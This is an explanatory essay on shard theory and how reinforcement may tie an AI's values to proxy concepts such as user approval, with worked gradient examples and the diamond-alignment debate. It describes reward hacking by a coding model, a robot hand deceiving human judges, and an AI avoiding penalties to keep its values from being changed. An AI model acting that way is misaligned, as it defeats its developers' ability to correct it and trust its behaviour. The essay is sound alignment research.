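# Shard theory and knowing without caring: when reinforcement ties values to proxy concepts

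## Shard theory and the gap between knowing and caring

Shard theory is an account of how a learner, whether a human brain or an artificial neural network, acquires its values. Quintin Pope and Alex Turner set it out in 2022, when Turner was a postdoctoral researcher at the Center for Human-Compatible AI in Berkeley. On their account, reward strengthens the thoughts that led to it rather than giving the learner a goal directly. With enough repetition, those thoughts become lasting influences on the learner's decisions. Pope and Turner first wrote about people, with AI in mind, and researchers now apply the theory to language models.

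A machine could represent human values accurately enough to predict what people would praise or resent, and still not be motivated by them. This is the knowing–caring gap. The writers who first warned of it imagined a machine that stores its goal separately from its knowledge. According to shard theory, nothing that learns is built this way, which raises the question of whether a learning system could still have the gap.

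### The genie that knows

A classical argument holds that a highly capable AI will understand what people want, but that this doesn't determine how it will act. The argument is a reply to the common reassurance that it is safe to ask an AI far more capable than any person to do what people want. According to that reassurance, an AI that couldn't understand what people want wouldn't be capable enough to do much harm, and one that could understand would do it. Joe Carlsmith, in *How human like do safe AI motivations need to be*, cites the reply by its slogan, "the genie knows but doesn't care".

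The argument depends mostly on timing. Programmers write the machine's criteria for choosing before the machine understands much, relying on their own imperfect understanding of what people value. The machine then learns, perhaps rewrites parts of itself, and ends up understanding human values better than its makers did. But it still uses its original criteria to decide what to do with that understanding. The programmers could add an instruction to adopt the right values once the machine understands them, but they would have to write that in code too, with some test for which values are right, and any mistake in the test would persist. The machine might correctly predict that its makers will regret their wording, but its criteria need not give that prediction any weight.

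This reasoning assumes that a mind has two separable parts. One is a model of the world, which improves with experience and may come to include a detailed account of human values. The other is a goal, usually in the form of a utility function, which assigns a score to every possible outcome. The machine uses the model to predict the outcome of each action and the goal to choose among those outcomes. A better model makes the machine more effective without changing its goal. The orthogonality thesis, a standard premise in this literature, holds more generally that a system with any level of intelligence could have more or less any goal.

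By itself, the argument shows only that understanding need not lead to caring. It gives no estimate of how often a particular way of building machines would produce understanding without caring. Proponents often turn to evolution to support the claim that indifference is likely. Wilbin gives the usual version when introducing an interview with a guest who expects AI goals to go wrong by default. Natural selection favoured people who reproduced, and pleasure was one of the means. People now get the pleasure while using birth control. They can understand that this defeats the original "purpose", and they do not mind. The guest thinks that current methods of training AI have the same structural problem.

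### How neural networks learn

That comparison concerns minds that develop by learning, as today's AI systems do, rather than minds that somebody programmed. A neural network is a very large set of adjustable numbers, called parameters, that together turn an input into an output. Developers choose a measure of error or success, and a training algorithm repeatedly adjusts the parameters in whatever direction improves that measure. Nobody writes concepts or goals into the network, so any that it has are products of this training.

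Language models begin with pretraining, in which the model tries to predict each next word, or fragment of a word, in an enormous body of text. Each error leads to a small correction. Researchers call this self-supervised learning because the text supplies the right answers without human labels. A network can more easily predict what a character in a novel will do next, or what an angry customer will write, if it represents what people want and what they blame each other for. Pretraining therefore leaves a model with many human concepts, including moral ones.

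In reinforcement learning, the learner acts and receives a reward, a number that measures how well it did but doesn't indicate what it should have done instead. The algorithm adjusts the learner's parameters to make whatever led to high reward more likely. *Shard Theory: An Overview* (Udell, 2022) describes the developer's role as choosing a reinforcement schedule, which pairs situations with rewards. Developers can write a simple rule to assign the rewards or have human overseers assign them.

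Training on human feedback is the form of reinforcement learning that turned pretrained models into assistants. Developers show people pairs of answers and ask which is better, then train another model to predict these judgements and use its scores as the reward. This rewards answers that people would judge good, which are usually, though not always, answers that do them good. In an interview with Filan (2023), host of the AI safety podcast AXRP, Pope described the finished product as a huge predictive system with a little reinforcement learning on top to point it in useful directions. Developers have since enlarged the reinforcement stage a good deal, especially with coding and mathematics tasks where a program can check the answer, but it still mostly comes after pretraining.

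### What the theory assumes about the brain

Pope thinks that human brains work in broadly the same way, and shard theory rests on three assumptions to that effect.

Shard theory assumes that the brain learns most of what it knows from scratch. As Pope explained to Filan, the genome lays out the brain's regions and their general wiring, keeps the heart beating and supplies some reflexes, such as flinching from pain. It does not supply an understanding of language or circuitry that makes a person want ice cream on seeing it. The theory also assumes that the brain learns by prediction, the counterpart of pretraining. The brain constantly predicts sensory input, from the next second to much further ahead, and corrects itself when it is wrong. Finally, the theory assumes that the brain learns by reinforcement. Simple circuits specified by the genome respond to things like sugar on the tongue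 by strengthening whatever the brain was doing just before. Signals that reliably come before a reward start to act as rewards themselves, so a dog trainer who makes the same sound before every treat can eventually reward the dog with the sound.

Filan pressed hardest on learning from scratch. Twins who grow up in separate homes share many preferences, and Filan suggested that this might extend to how often they go to church. That is hard to explain if the genome specifies only a taste for sugar and a few reflexes. Pope denied that the theory makes people blank slates, and said he would guess that any given trait is about half genetic. On his account, the genome acts indirectly, by setting what a person finds rewarding. Someone whose circuits respond strongly to sugar, for example, will probably grow up with a sweet tooth. Pope conceded that religious habits are a harder case and suggested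 that some people's circuits might reward the feeling of awe. This answer is coherent, but the more complicated the inner states that innate circuits can detect, the less of a person's values the theory can trace to simple rewards and experience. The dispute matters less for artificial networks, which have no genome and begin from random parameters.

ErisApprentice (2024) raises a different objection in *Shard Theory - is it true for humans?*, which compares the theory with findings in psychology and neuroscience. The theory's emphasis on context resembles what psychologists know about conditioning, but ErisApprentice objects that the theory leaves out top-down influences, which may make value learning in the brain less local than it suggests. Pope had already partly answered this in the interview by saying that the context that activates an influence can be a person's own train of thought,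 as when someone notices that they are thinking rudely about a colleague and steers away from it.

### Values without a stored goal

Shard theory uses the word "value" much more broadly than ordinary speech, where it suggests something weighty like honesty or loyalty. In shard theory, a value is any influence on decisions that becomes active in some contexts, from wanting a donut to caring about a friend. A shard is a set of these influences that grew out of similar rewards and is active in similar situations. The summary in CHAI's *The Shard Theory of Human Values* (2022) gives the example of a person who sees a friend smile, which triggers reward. The reward triggers credit assignment, the part of learning that determines which thoughts are strengthened. In this case, they are the thoughts that led to the smile, such as the decision to spend time with the friend or to tell a joke. Many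 such occasions build up a friendship shard.

Values in this sense affect both which plans a person thinks of and which of those plans the person prefers. Pope illustrates the first effect with someone working out how to get a friend's mother out of a burning building. That person will think of the fire brigade. A plan in which the building explodes and the mother comes flying out would also satisfy the letter of the request, but it won't occur to them, so they never have to weigh it and reject it.

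On this view, a person has no place in the head where a goal is written down. Pope told Filan that reward is "the chisel that shapes those values", not the thing the learner values, though Turner later qualified this position. Pope said much the same of the language model GPT-4, which was rewarded for accurate prediction in training but does not pursue it when answering a question. Udell gives the example of heroin. People know that the drug would stimulate their reward circuitry enormously, but most avoid it because they can foresee what it would do to everything else they care about. People can therefore understand reward quite well without wanting as much of it as possible.

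Everyday failures of self-control are also evidence for shard theory. Hiding a packet of Oreos from yourself makes sense if the pull towards an Oreo switches on only when the Oreo is in view, because the shards active in calmer moments can lead you to hide it. It would be pointless if you had one fixed score for eating an Oreo and another for staying fit, since you could weigh the two once and act on the result. The example doesn't favour shard theory over every rival, however. Economists explain the same behaviour by supposing that people give too much weight to the immediate present.

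Shard theorists differ over how far to take the denial. Udell regards a person's shards as a rough, compressed utility function, small enough to fit in a brain, and expects that the behaviour of shards that bargained perfectly with each other would largely match the classical picture. Pope once held a similar view but had come to doubt it by 2023, because shards could strike all the right bargains only by forecasting every situation the person might later face, and the computation needed would probably grow exponentially. He was also somewhat sceptical that any method could point an intelligent system at an arbitrary goal, and therefore of the orthogonality thesis. Both versions of the theory allow behaviour that looks steadily goal-directed from outside.

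### Two training signals

The learner Pope and Turner described in 2022 has two sources of correction, which is the detail that matters most for the gap between knowing and caring. Reward builds its values, and prediction builds its world model, meaning its knowledge of how things go, including its concepts of objects, other people and itself.

Knowing and caring depend on each other. Udell argues that reward comes too rarely to turn a random network into a capable one in a complicated environment, so an intelligent learner also needs the steady corrections that come from prediction. And a network cannot have a shard for a concept it does not represent. Values, in turn, affect what a learner comes to know. If reward has drawn a child towards other children, the child will spend more time with them and so learn more about them. Values even influence predictions. Pope mentioned an experiment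 in which researchers penalize groups of beetles for breeding too fast. People who try to guess the outcome tend to imagine that the beetles will nobly hold back, a prediction based more on human ideas of good conduct than on biology.

Learning from prediction and learning from reward are still different processes. A failed prediction pushes the learner towards a more accurate picture of the world, whatever the learner wants. A reward strengthens whatever steered the decision, and it can do that without making any belief more accurate. Pope described an experiment in which researchers sprayed very salty water into rats' mouths, and the rats learned to avoid the sprayer. When the researchers then injected a compound that mimics severe salt deprivation, the rats went straight to the sprayer and tried to get salt water out of it, although all their experiences of it had been unpleasant. Their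 knowledge of the sprayer had not changed, but its effect on their behaviour had reversed. Pope and the researcher Steve Byrnes both think the genome specifies a circuit that can find "salt" in the rat's learned world model and make it attractive when the body needs it. That is awkward for a theory in which values come from past rewards, and Pope treats it as a special provision for emergencies in which trial and error would kill the animal.

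How tightly a network's values are tied to its knowledge may vary. Udell allows that a learner's shards might all draw on one common set of concepts, or that some might keep their own feature detectors. In the second case, the learner could refine its general concept of a friend's wellbeing for years while an old shard kept responding to the friend's smile.

In language models the two signals are further apart in time than in people, whose reward circuits are active from birth. Pope was interested in a method that narrows this gap by attaching labels for good and bad behaviour to the pretraining text. The model learns to predict both kinds of text, and its operators later set the label to "good". Pope saw this as close to reinforcement learning throughout pretraining. The model also learns thoroughly what bad behaviour looks like, and the label determines whether it produces the good kind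 or the bad.

In the usual order of training, a model acquires human concepts before it receives most of its rewards, and Carlsmith thinks this weakens the comparison with evolution. Natural selection could not have made early humans care about inclusive genetic fitness, the spread of one's genes through oneself and one's relatives, because nobody had the concept until recently. A language model has concepts of helpfulness, harmlessness and honesty early, which makes them more likely to shape its motives. Carlsmith also grants that a system can know what these words mean without being motivated by them. Shard theory makes that concession precise, because a system needs a concept in order to value what it refers to, but nothing in the theory makes having the concept sufficient. This leaves open whether a model could learn an accurate concept of human welfare by predicting text, then go through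 all of its rewarded training without reward ever tying a decision to that concept.

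## How reward ties a decision influence to a concept

In shard theory, a learner comes to care about something only when an influence on its decisions becomes attached to a concept in its world model, which is called binding. Once reward has bound an influence to a concept, the learner steers towards whatever that concept refers to, which may be a friend's smile rather than the friend's welfare. Shard theory holds that binding depends on which concepts were active when the learner made a rewarded decision, meaning those it was representing at that moment and that were available to steer the decision.

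### A baby and a pouch of juice

In *Shard Theory*, a sequence of essays written with Charles Foster and Logan Smith, Pope and Turner explain binding with a story about a baby who likes juice. The baby starts with reflexes, such as grasping and sucking, and a lot of aimless movement. Eventually a juice pouch ends up in its mouth, and the sugar sets off a reward circuit. Credit assignment strengthens what the brain was doing just before, which included seeing a pouch nearby and reaching for it. The next time the baby sees a pouch, it is a little more likely to reach. At this stage the influence is little more than a rule for grabbing a pouch in front of the baby, and it does nothing when the pouch is behind the baby.

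Meanwhile, the baby's world model improves through prediction. The baby learns that the pouch still exists when it looks away, and roughly where pouches tend to be. If it turns round, finds the pouch and drinks, the reward strengthens the turning as well as the grabbing. If it crawls to where it last saw the pouch, the reward also strengthens the use of that memory. These influences respond to the thought of juice as well as the sight of it, and together they form a juice shard. According to CHAI's summary, credit assignment generalizes the thoughts that led to a reward as well as strengthening them, so the influences also extend beyond the situations that produced them.

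An older child can plan, which means imagining an action and using the world model to predict where it leads. Pope and Turner describe the shard's part in planning as bidding. The juice shard makes the child more likely to adopt plans that the world model predicts will lead to juice, and perhaps less likely to adopt plans that won't. Other shards also make the child more or less likely to adopt the same plans, and the child needs to settle on a single coherent one. The juice shard's influence now no longer depends on the particular movements that earned the early rewards. A child who has never stood on a chair to reach a shelf can work out that doing so would lead to juice, and want to do it for that reason.

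Readers of these essays have questioned how much planning a shard does. Turner gives the example of Alice, an atheist whose boyfriend Rick is religious. Reward has given her influences tied to Rick's happiness and to Rick's liking her, and both favour a plan in which she converts. Her other values would oppose converting just to please him, so she is drawn to church for more respectable reasons, like curiosity. Going to church is itself rewarding, a religion shard grows, and she converts. One reader objected that if all of Alice's shards use the same world model, the ones that favour atheism should also predict the conversion. Turner guessed that some planning is subconscious, so that not every prediction reaches every shard, but admitted to being confused about the mechanism. Another reader proposed a much simpler shard, which causes a pang of longing when the thought of Rick's approval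 fades and favours any thought that brings it back, while most of the planning happens elsewhere. Reward can tie even this simpler kind of shard to a concept, because an influence can respond to a concept without doing any planning itself.

The juice example also needs an explanation of why the baby doesn't come to want its sugar-reward circuit to fire, since that firing caused the learning. Shard theorists answer that when the baby reached, its brain was representing a pouch, its position and perhaps the taste to come, but not the circuit, and the reward could strengthen only connections from things the brain was representing. Years later the child may learn about reward circuits in a biology lesson, but by then its decisions about juice already depend on the concept of juice, and learning a new fact doesn't change that. If someone offers to stimulate the circuit with an electrode, the child's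 world model predicts a future with no juice in it, so the juice shard gives the child no reason to accept.

This argument is stronger against the idea that the baby will value its reward circuit than against the idea that it will value the taste. A baby that has drunk juice before may well expect sweetness when it reaches, so the influence could attach to sweetness, or to the pleasure of drinking, as easily as to juice. Turner concedes something similar about adults. He thinks most people, unless they were very hungry, would choose the pleasure of eating pizza without the pizza over the pizza without the pleasure. The argument therefore explains why a learner needn't value the physical cause of its learning, but it doesn't establish that the learner will value the object an onlooker would name, in this case juice.

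### What the learner believes is happening

Credit assignment can work only with what is going on inside the learner. In Turner's thought experiment, captors blindfold you and convince you that you are about to taste a lollipop. They fake its smell and texture and use electricity to stimulate your taste buds exactly as a real lollipop would. Turner argues that you could not come to value electrical stimulation of your tongue this way, because you didn't know it was happening. You were thinking about a lollipop, so any reward strengthened thoughts about lollipops.

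Unpleasant surprises work the same way. Suppose you see a red lollipop, expect it to be good and lick it, but someone has coated it with a foul-tasting chemical. You become less likely to think such a lollipop looks good and to decide to lick one. If the thought "someone may have tampered with this" never crossed your mind beforehand, the episode itself neither strengthens nor weakens it.

Turner gives an extreme example in which a villain ties you to a chair and stimulates your reward circuitry to turn you into an addict. You could in principle protect your values by imagining that you were saving a puppy's life, so vividly that your brain's credit assignment attributed the reward to the rescue. The stimulation would then make you more altruistic. Turner doubts that people can manage this. In practice, a person with a wire in the brain's reward centre knows about the wire and would probably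 come to want more stimulation.

Turner practises a milder version. If a friend compliments one of his essays, his default reaction might be to feel good about the compliment, which he expects would make him more inclined to seek approval. He tries instead to go back over the careful thinking that led to the essay, hoping the good feeling will reinforce that thinking. Turner calls this a hunch and has no rigorous argument that it works. It also depends on whether the brain reinforces thoughts that come after the pleasant news, which is a question for neuroscience that the thought experiments can't settle.

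An AI developer may give a high reward because an answer helped the user, but the training algorithm receives only the number. If the model was representing the answer as something the user would like, the reward can strengthen that representation, whatever the developer intended. "The user approves" is then a proxy concept for "the user is better off", because the two occur together in training but diverge elsewhere.

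### A single step of learning

A very small learner makes this precise. Suppose that it has one decision to make, whether or not to give a certain answer, and that it represents several concepts. Let fᵢ be how active concept i is, from 0 to 1, and let wᵢ be its weight, meaning how strongly the concept pushes towards giving the answer. The probability of giving it is

p = σ(Σ wᵢfᵢ), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ).

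The learner multiplies each concept's activity by its weight and adds up the results, and the function σ converts the total into a probability. The probability is one half when the total is zero, and it rises as the total increases.

Many reinforcement learners use policy-gradient methods, which adjust the policy, meaning whatever turns a situation into probabilities of actions. If the learner gives the answer and receives reward R, each weight changes by

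Δwᵢ = η(R − b)(1 − p)fᵢ.

Here η is the step size, which scales each update, and b is a baseline, usually an estimate of the expected reward. A reward equal to the baseline leaves the weights unchanged, and a lower reward reduces the weights of the active concepts. The factor (1 − p)fᵢ is the rate at which the logarithm of p rises with wᵢ. It shrinks as p approaches 1, so taking an action that was already almost certain changes the weights little. If the learner withholds the answer, the change is −η(R − b)pfᵢ, so a reward above the baseline reduces the weights of the active concepts.

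Suppose all the weights start at zero, which makes p = 0.5, and set η = 1 and R − b = 1. Each weight then increases by half its concept's activity. The table gives the new weight for three concepts and the probability that the learner would give the answer in a later situation where that concept alone is fully active.

| Concept | Activity when rewarded | Gain in weight | Later probability if it alone is active |
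|---|---|---|---|
| The user will approve | 1 | 0.5 | 62% |
| The user will be better off | 0.2 | 0.1 | 52% |
| The user's long-term interests | 0 | 0 | 50% |

After one reward, the prospect of approval noticeably influences this learner's decisions, the prospect of doing good barely influences them, and its concept of the user's long-term interests has no effect. This would be true even if that concept were more accurate than any human adviser's, because the formula doesn't measure accuracy. The result is a small example of the gap between knowing and caring, and it arises without a separate goal module. However, one step can't show where long training would lead, because concepts that are active together go on to compete for credit.

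The learner also learns only from what it does. Some other algorithms are mathematically guaranteed to find the behaviour with the highest reward. One of them, value iteration, keeps a table of the value of every possible state and repeatedly passes value back from each state to the states that lead to it. Turner notes that if a drug on the other side of the world were rewarding enough, value iteration would eventually send you there to take it. In his view the guarantee is irrelevant to real learners, because an AI that tried every action at least once would soon destroy itself. A policy-gradient learner that never tries the drug gets no reward from it, so it develops no decision influence towards taking it.

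In a language model, each token (a word or fragment of a word) is an action of this sort. The probability of a whole response is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so the logarithm of that probability is a sum with one term per token. If the developers give a single reward at the end, the basic form of the method multiplies every term by the same R − b. A sentence of reasoning that settled the answer therefore gets the same multiplier as one that made no difference to it.

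### When training changes the concepts too

The small learner has a fixed list of concepts, and training changes only their weights. A deep network computes its concepts in many layers, and training adjusts the parameters in all of them. Let θ be a parameter that affects the decision only by making concept i more or less active. The same calculus shows that a rewarded step changes it by

Δθ = η(R − b)(1 − p)wᵢ(∂fᵢ/∂θ),

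where the last factor is how much the concept's activity responds to θ. A concept's weight grows in proportion to its activity, and its activity grows in proportion to its weight.

Suppose that the concept of the user being better off already had a weight of 0.4 from earlier training, that p was still 0.5 and that activity responded to θ one for one. The step would raise θ by 0.2, and the concept's activity in that situation would rise from 0.2 to about 0.4. The concept would then be about twice as active when the next reward came. Earlier training could therefore help a concept that was only faintly active, though the same process would favour the approval concept if that had the larger weight. Neither formula changes a concept with no weight and no activity, but such a concept can still change if it shares parameters with other concepts, as concepts in real networks often do.

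Turner came to think that his early description of reward had missed this side of learning. His 2022 essay originally described reward as reinforcing the computations that came before it. On 15 November of that year he revised the essay, explaining that reward is not generally limited to strengthening existing computations. In the new version, he describes reward as making certain kinds of actions more likely in certain kinds of situations, and as building new structure in the learner by doing so. For example, a person who buys too much pizza can end up with a new thought, such as "I shouldn't buy pizza when I'm mostly full".

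The amendment makes the theory less precise, because if reward can create new computations, the concepts active at the time can't fully predict what the learner will come to value. Turner still expects existing concepts to have an advantage. Someone who already runs away from wolves and is then frightened by a bear can easily learn to run away from large furry animals in general, because they have already learned most of what this requires. The mathematical counterpart is the neural tangent kernel, which describes how a small training step on one input changes a network's output on others. Turner notes that the kernel seems to adapt during training, so that a network learns faster when the new material is similar to what it has already learned. This supports only a tendency. A model with a well-developed concept of approval will probably build on it, but the size of the advantage will vary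 by network and task.

He added another qualification in September 2023, limiting the essay to model-free policy-gradient methods, which adjust behaviour directly instead of searching through predicted outcomes. One critic replied that this doesn't help much, because a network trained by a model-free method can learn to plan, or even to run its own internal reinforcement-learning procedure. What the network pursues then depends on the inner procedure as well as the outer one. The objection also applies to the juice story, because the older child in it is a planner. The formula describes how reward changes the policy that does the planning, but is much less informative about what that planning will find.

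### The reasoning and its cause

Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer, which might reveal which concepts were active. *Training a Reward Hacker Despite Perfect Labels* (2025), by ariana_azarbal, vgillioz and Turner (as TurnTrout), reports that a model trained only on honest solutions to coding problems cheated more afterwards, apparently because the reasoning behind those solutions had focused on passing the tests. Turner took the result as support for his view of reward.

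A commenter in *RL generalization is controlled by why the policy took an action* thought that this conflated two claims. One is that what a model writes on the way to an answer affects how it behaves in new situations. The other is that "why a model produces its output tokens affects how it will generalise". The commenter thought the experiment tested the claim about written reasoning, whereas Turner's earlier essays were closer to the claim about causes.

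The claim about written reasoning is easier to defend because the reasoning is part of the output. If a model reaches a rewarded answer by a particular line of argument, training makes that argument more probable. The cause of the text is harder to identify. Training pushes the network towards whatever change most easily makes the same tokens more likely, and in principle this could strengthen a different computation from the one that produced them. For example, a model might write "she'll be better off knowing the truth" and give an honest answer, either out of concern for the user's welfare or because it predicts that graders like to read such sentences. Reward will make these sentences more common in both cases, and readers can't tell from the transcript whether reward strengthened the concern or the prediction.

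The small learner shows that this isn't just a complication of large networks. A concept's contribution to the decision is wᵢfᵢ, but the change in its weight depends on fᵢ alone. Suppose the approval concept has a weight of 2 and an activity of 0.5, while the welfare concept is fully active with a weight of zero. Only approval contributes to the decision, and p is about 0.73. With η and R − b still at 1, approval's weight rises by about 0.13 and welfare's by about 0.27, twice as much, even though welfare played no part in the decision. In a deep network, the change in activity has the opposite effect, since it favours concepts that already have weight. Reward therefore strengthens the concepts that were active during the decision, which overlap with the concepts that caused it but aren't always the same. This is partly good news for anyone hoping to instil concern for welfare, because a model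 that acts for approval while also representing the user's welfare could acquire some concern for that welfare.

The commenter was more confident in the claim about written reasoning, but still thought the claim about causes was probably true to a large extent. The commenter thought that persuading a sceptic about causes would require either an argument that the two claims are nearly equivalent or a direct test, which would have to keep the written reasoning the same while changing the computation that produced it. *Vestigial reasoning in RL* gives a further reason for caution about transcripts. It argues that models don't use many of the patterns in their written reasoning to reach their answers, and that these patterns are better understood as leftovers from training. This can happen even when the text appears to state the model's true reasons. The post presents this general picture with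 some confidence, but allows that parts may be badly wrong and calls for more experiments. The picture fits the arithmetic of a single final reward, which gives unused sentences the same multiplier as useful ones.

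## Which of several correlated concepts gets the credit

When a developer rewards a helpful answer, the reward usually fits several of the model's concepts. The answer did the user some good, the user liked it, and it resembled other answers that graders score highly. Shard theorists and their critics think three things determine which concept comes to steer the model: how early the model learned it, how strongly it was active when rewards came, and how well it predicts reward. Developers have some control over the first two. The third is harder to control, and a proxy often predicts reward better than the intended concept because a user's rating follows their approval more closely than their welfare.

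### Teaching an agent to want diamonds

Turner worked through a contest of this kind in *A shot at the diamond-alignment problem* (2022), a story about training an AI to make lots of diamonds. He chose diamonds because they avoid the question of what a good future looks like while still testing whether developers can give an AI a particular value. Even an AI that kills everyone is acceptable in the story, provided it really is after diamonds. Turner made up many of the details and expected many to be wrong, but he found the outline plausible.

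The AI gets its concept of a diamond from pretraining. It then learns to move around by imitating people in a simulation, some of whom walk towards diamonds because they want them. After that, the developers start rewarding it for approaching diamonds. Turner expects the AI to learn the rule "if there is a diamond nearby, approach it" easily, because it already has the concept and the skill.

"Go to gems", "go to shiny objects" and "go to objects" would earn the same rewards as "go to diamonds", so the developers add a contrast set. They penalize the AI for approaching a sapphire, five chairs, a white shiny object that isn't a diamond, or a small object that isn't a diamond. Going to shiny things now earns penalties as well as rewards, while going to diamonds earns only rewards. The developers could also look inside the network to see which features a diamond activates, and adjust the scenes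 until only the diamond feature separates the rewarded approaches from the penalized ones. Training without such contrasts can go wrong. In the video game CoinRun, an agent trained on levels where the coin was always at the right-hand end learned to head right.

The contrast set has to come early, because an AI that wanted shiny objects and knew it was in training could avoid the sapphires just to stop the developers from changing its values. Turner argues that at this early stage the AI knows nothing about the training process, so its behaviour shows what actually motivates it, and the penalties change that motivation.

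Charles Foster suggested strengthening the right concept by putting a label reading "diamond" under the diamond. The label should activate the AI's diamond concept more fully, and Turner expects more strongly active features to have more influence on the gradient, the direction in which training changes the parameters. This agrees with the formula for the small learner, in which a concept's weight changes in proportion to its activity.

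The AI then moves on to mazes, chess and other tasks, each of which ends with a diamond and a reward. The diamond shard influences decisions in all of them, so it gains more strength than shards for particular games. Meanwhile the AI keeps learning more advanced concepts, and some of these might identify the rewarded actions slightly better than "diamond" does. Turner thinks these concepts will receive little gradient, because once decisions based on one concept reliably earn the reward, training has little left to improve and puts little pressure on the AI to base decisions on another.

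Several readers doubted this step. One thought that training might keep moving towards stranger and more effective concepts until the AI became sophisticated enough to want to stop it. Another asked why the diamond shard would keep controlling how the AI solves a maze, since training might more easily produce a separate maze-solving module unrelated to diamonds. Turner answered that this was a question of degree, and that people who take up a fun new activity don't usually lose their other values. In *Contra shard theory in the context of the diamond maximizer*, Nate Soares doubts both that the diamond shard would form and that it would still lead to real diamonds after the AI had reflected on its values.

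Turner's AI also ends up with weak values for human approval and for reward itself. The approval value stays weak because approval causes few of the rewards, so the AI is seldom thinking about it when a reward arrives. The reward value stays weak because the AI can't value reward until it understands that it is in training, and by then the diamond shard is well established. To teach the AI to prefer more diamonds, the developers offer it a choice between two diamonds for certain, with a penalty, and an even chance of five diamonds, with a reward. This stage of training might make the reward value somewhat stronger, because a preference for reward would lead to the same choice as a preference for more diamonds.

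The reason Turner gives for weak approval doesn't apply to an AI assistant trained on human feedback, because its reward measures approval. One reader asked whether the same story would work with "satisfy humans" in place of "approach diamonds". Turner didn't expect that version to go well as written. He wanted such an AI to have a range of values, and thought "satisfy humans" would probably be a bad choice for its only value concerning people.

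### When the labels are wrong

John Wentworth, another alignment researcher, thought that most of the steps in *A shot at the diamond-alignment problem* were right but that the story had a fatal flaw, because it assumes that the developers never make a mistake about which approaches to reward. The concept of a diamond predicts only their correct decisions, while a concept of the labelling process, meaning whatever leads the developers to give a reward, also predicts their mistakes. Once the AI has such a concept, Wentworth argued, reward will strengthen it more than the diamond concept, because it fits some cases that the diamond concept gets wrong and hardly ever gets wrong a case that the diamond concept fits.

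Pope replied that learners rarely discover the hidden causes of what they observe. People learn about their reward circuits from neuroscience, not by inferring them from the pattern of their pleasures. When people do guess at a hidden cause, they usually get it wrong, as when they blame natural disasters on an angry god. He added that neural networks readily memorize exceptions to a simple rule rather than learn a deeper one. Turner pictured the developers judging between 50 and 1,000 approaches, at a stage when the AI already had a concept of diamonds but had never encountered the developers' labelling. He saw no reason for it to construct a new concept when it could use the one it had.

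Wentworth accepted part of this and narrowed his claim. He argued that the AI doesn't need to understand the whole labelling process, because people's mistakes usually follow simple patterns and a concept that captures one of them is enough. In one well-known experiment with human feedback, a simulated robot hand learned to hover in front of a ball so that it appeared to the human judges to be grasping it. The diamond story could similarly go wrong through convincing fakes. An AI might well already have a concept that covers both diamonds and fakes good enough to fool most people, because both end up in the same kinds of jewellery.

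Wentworth also distinguished between missing rewards and rewarding the wrong thing. Turner's examples were of missed rewards, such as developers who rewarded 99% of approaches to cut gems but only 90% of approaches to uncut ones, or who were grumpy for five minutes and missed some rewards. Wentworth considered these fairly harmless. He thought the dangerous mistake was to reward something the developers don't want, such as an approach to a fake, because this strengthens a concept that would later lead the AI to choose fakes over diamonds. Turner still wasn't very worried. He expected many other rewards, such as those from video games where the AI collects diamonds, to strengthen the diamond shard, which would then deprive the rival of reinforcement. But a concept of things that look like diamonds would fit most of those rewards too, so his answer depends on the diamond concept already being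 much stronger.

Pope expected an imperfect fit to produce a mixture of many shards, each embodying a slightly different idea of a diamond. The AI might prefer polished, well-cut stones to giant slabs of pure diamond, for example, because the people rewarding it think of diamonds as jewellery. Wentworth replied that a mixture of shards needn't produce a mixture of behaviour. He expected a shard's weight to grow exponentially with the amount of information about the labels that it predicted correctly, so even a handful of mistakes in the labels could put the shards that exploit them in control. Turner thought the effect of errors was closer to proportional, and added that if growth really were exponential, his own story would probably fail even with perfect labels. Wentworth later said that his argument didn't need exponential growth, because other assumptions, such as long training on varied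 data, would lead to the same result.

### Whether the order of learning matters

Turner's story depends heavily on path dependence, the degree to which a model's early learning shapes its later learning. *Path dependence in ML inductive biases* defines the term a little more broadly, as the sensitivity of a model's behaviour to the details of its training. If path dependence is high, developers can greatly influence the finished model by intervening early, and a theory of what models learn has to account for the order of learning. If it is low, an early diamond shard gives little protection against a concept that fits the rewards better.

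Abram Demski, an alignment researcher who also commented on *A shot at the diamond-alignment problem*, suspected that path dependence is large in small networks and almost vanishes in very large ones. Each update moves a very large network's parameters only slightly, so the effects of successive updates roughly add up, whatever their order. He allowed that developers usually train larger networks on more data, which might cancel this out. He also questioned whether training builds on the successful shard at the expense of the others. A single step of gradient descent strengthens everything that would have contributed to the rewarded result, and Demski thought large networks may generalize well because they promote all the relevant hypotheses at once, roughly as ideal Bayesian reasoning would. He proposed one mechanism that might favour Turner's view: successful parts of a network could take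 over capacity from unsuccessful ones early in training, leaving the latter less room to grow. Overall, he thought it seemed too good to be true that gradient descent would depart from Bayesian learning in just the ways alignment needs. Turner replied that this gave no causal reason for the plan to fail.

The Bayesian comparison also bears on Wentworth's exponential. Suppose an ideal reasoner weighs two hypotheses, that rewards follow approval and that they follow welfare, each allowing a 5% chance of error. Each case where they disagree and the reward follows approval multiplies the odds in favour of approval by 0.95/0.05 = 19. After five such cases, even a reasoner who began with odds of a million to one on welfare would favour approval. If large networks learned like this, a head start would make very little difference.

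### Two concepts and one reward

Gradient training can behave quite differently from this ideal reasoner, as a model with only two concepts shows. Let W be +1 if an answer would be good for the user and −1 if it would be bad, and let A be +1 if the user would approve of it and −1 otherwise. Good and bad answers are equally common. The concepts disagree in a share ε of cases, half of them pleasing answers that do harm and half unwelcome answers that do good. The model represents both concepts perfectly. It earns a reward of A if it gives the answer and 0 if it withholds it, and it gives the answer with probability

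p = σ(w_A·A + w_W·W).

Here, approval corresponds to Wentworth's labelling process, and ε is the error rate of the labels. With ε = 0.05, a model that always followed approval would receive an average reward of 0.50 per case, and one that always followed welfare would receive nearly as much, 0.45.

Exact gradient ascent changes the weights in the direction that most increases the average reward, E[A·p]. The slope of p with respect to a weight is p(1 − p) times the value of the concept, so

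dw_A/dt = E[p(1 − p)·A²] and dw_W/dt = E[p(1 − p)·A·W],

where t is the amount of training, meaning the step size times the number of steps. A² is always 1, while A·W is 1 when the concepts agree and −1 when they disagree. Write s for the sum w_A + w_W, which decides the cases of agreement, and d for the difference w_A − w_W, which decides the disagreements. With g(x) = σ(x)(1 − σ(x)), the two equations become

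dw_A/dt = (1 − ε)g(s) + εg(d),

dw_W/dt = (1 − ε)g(s) − εg(d).

Every case adds to the weight on approval, but disagreements subtract from the weight on welfare. At the start both weights are zero, so g(s) and g(d) are equal, and welfare gains 1 − 2ε for every unit that approval gains. With 5% disagreement, this ratio is 0.9. Adding and subtracting the equations separates s from d:

ds/dt = 2(1 − ε)g(s) and dd/dt = 2εg(d).

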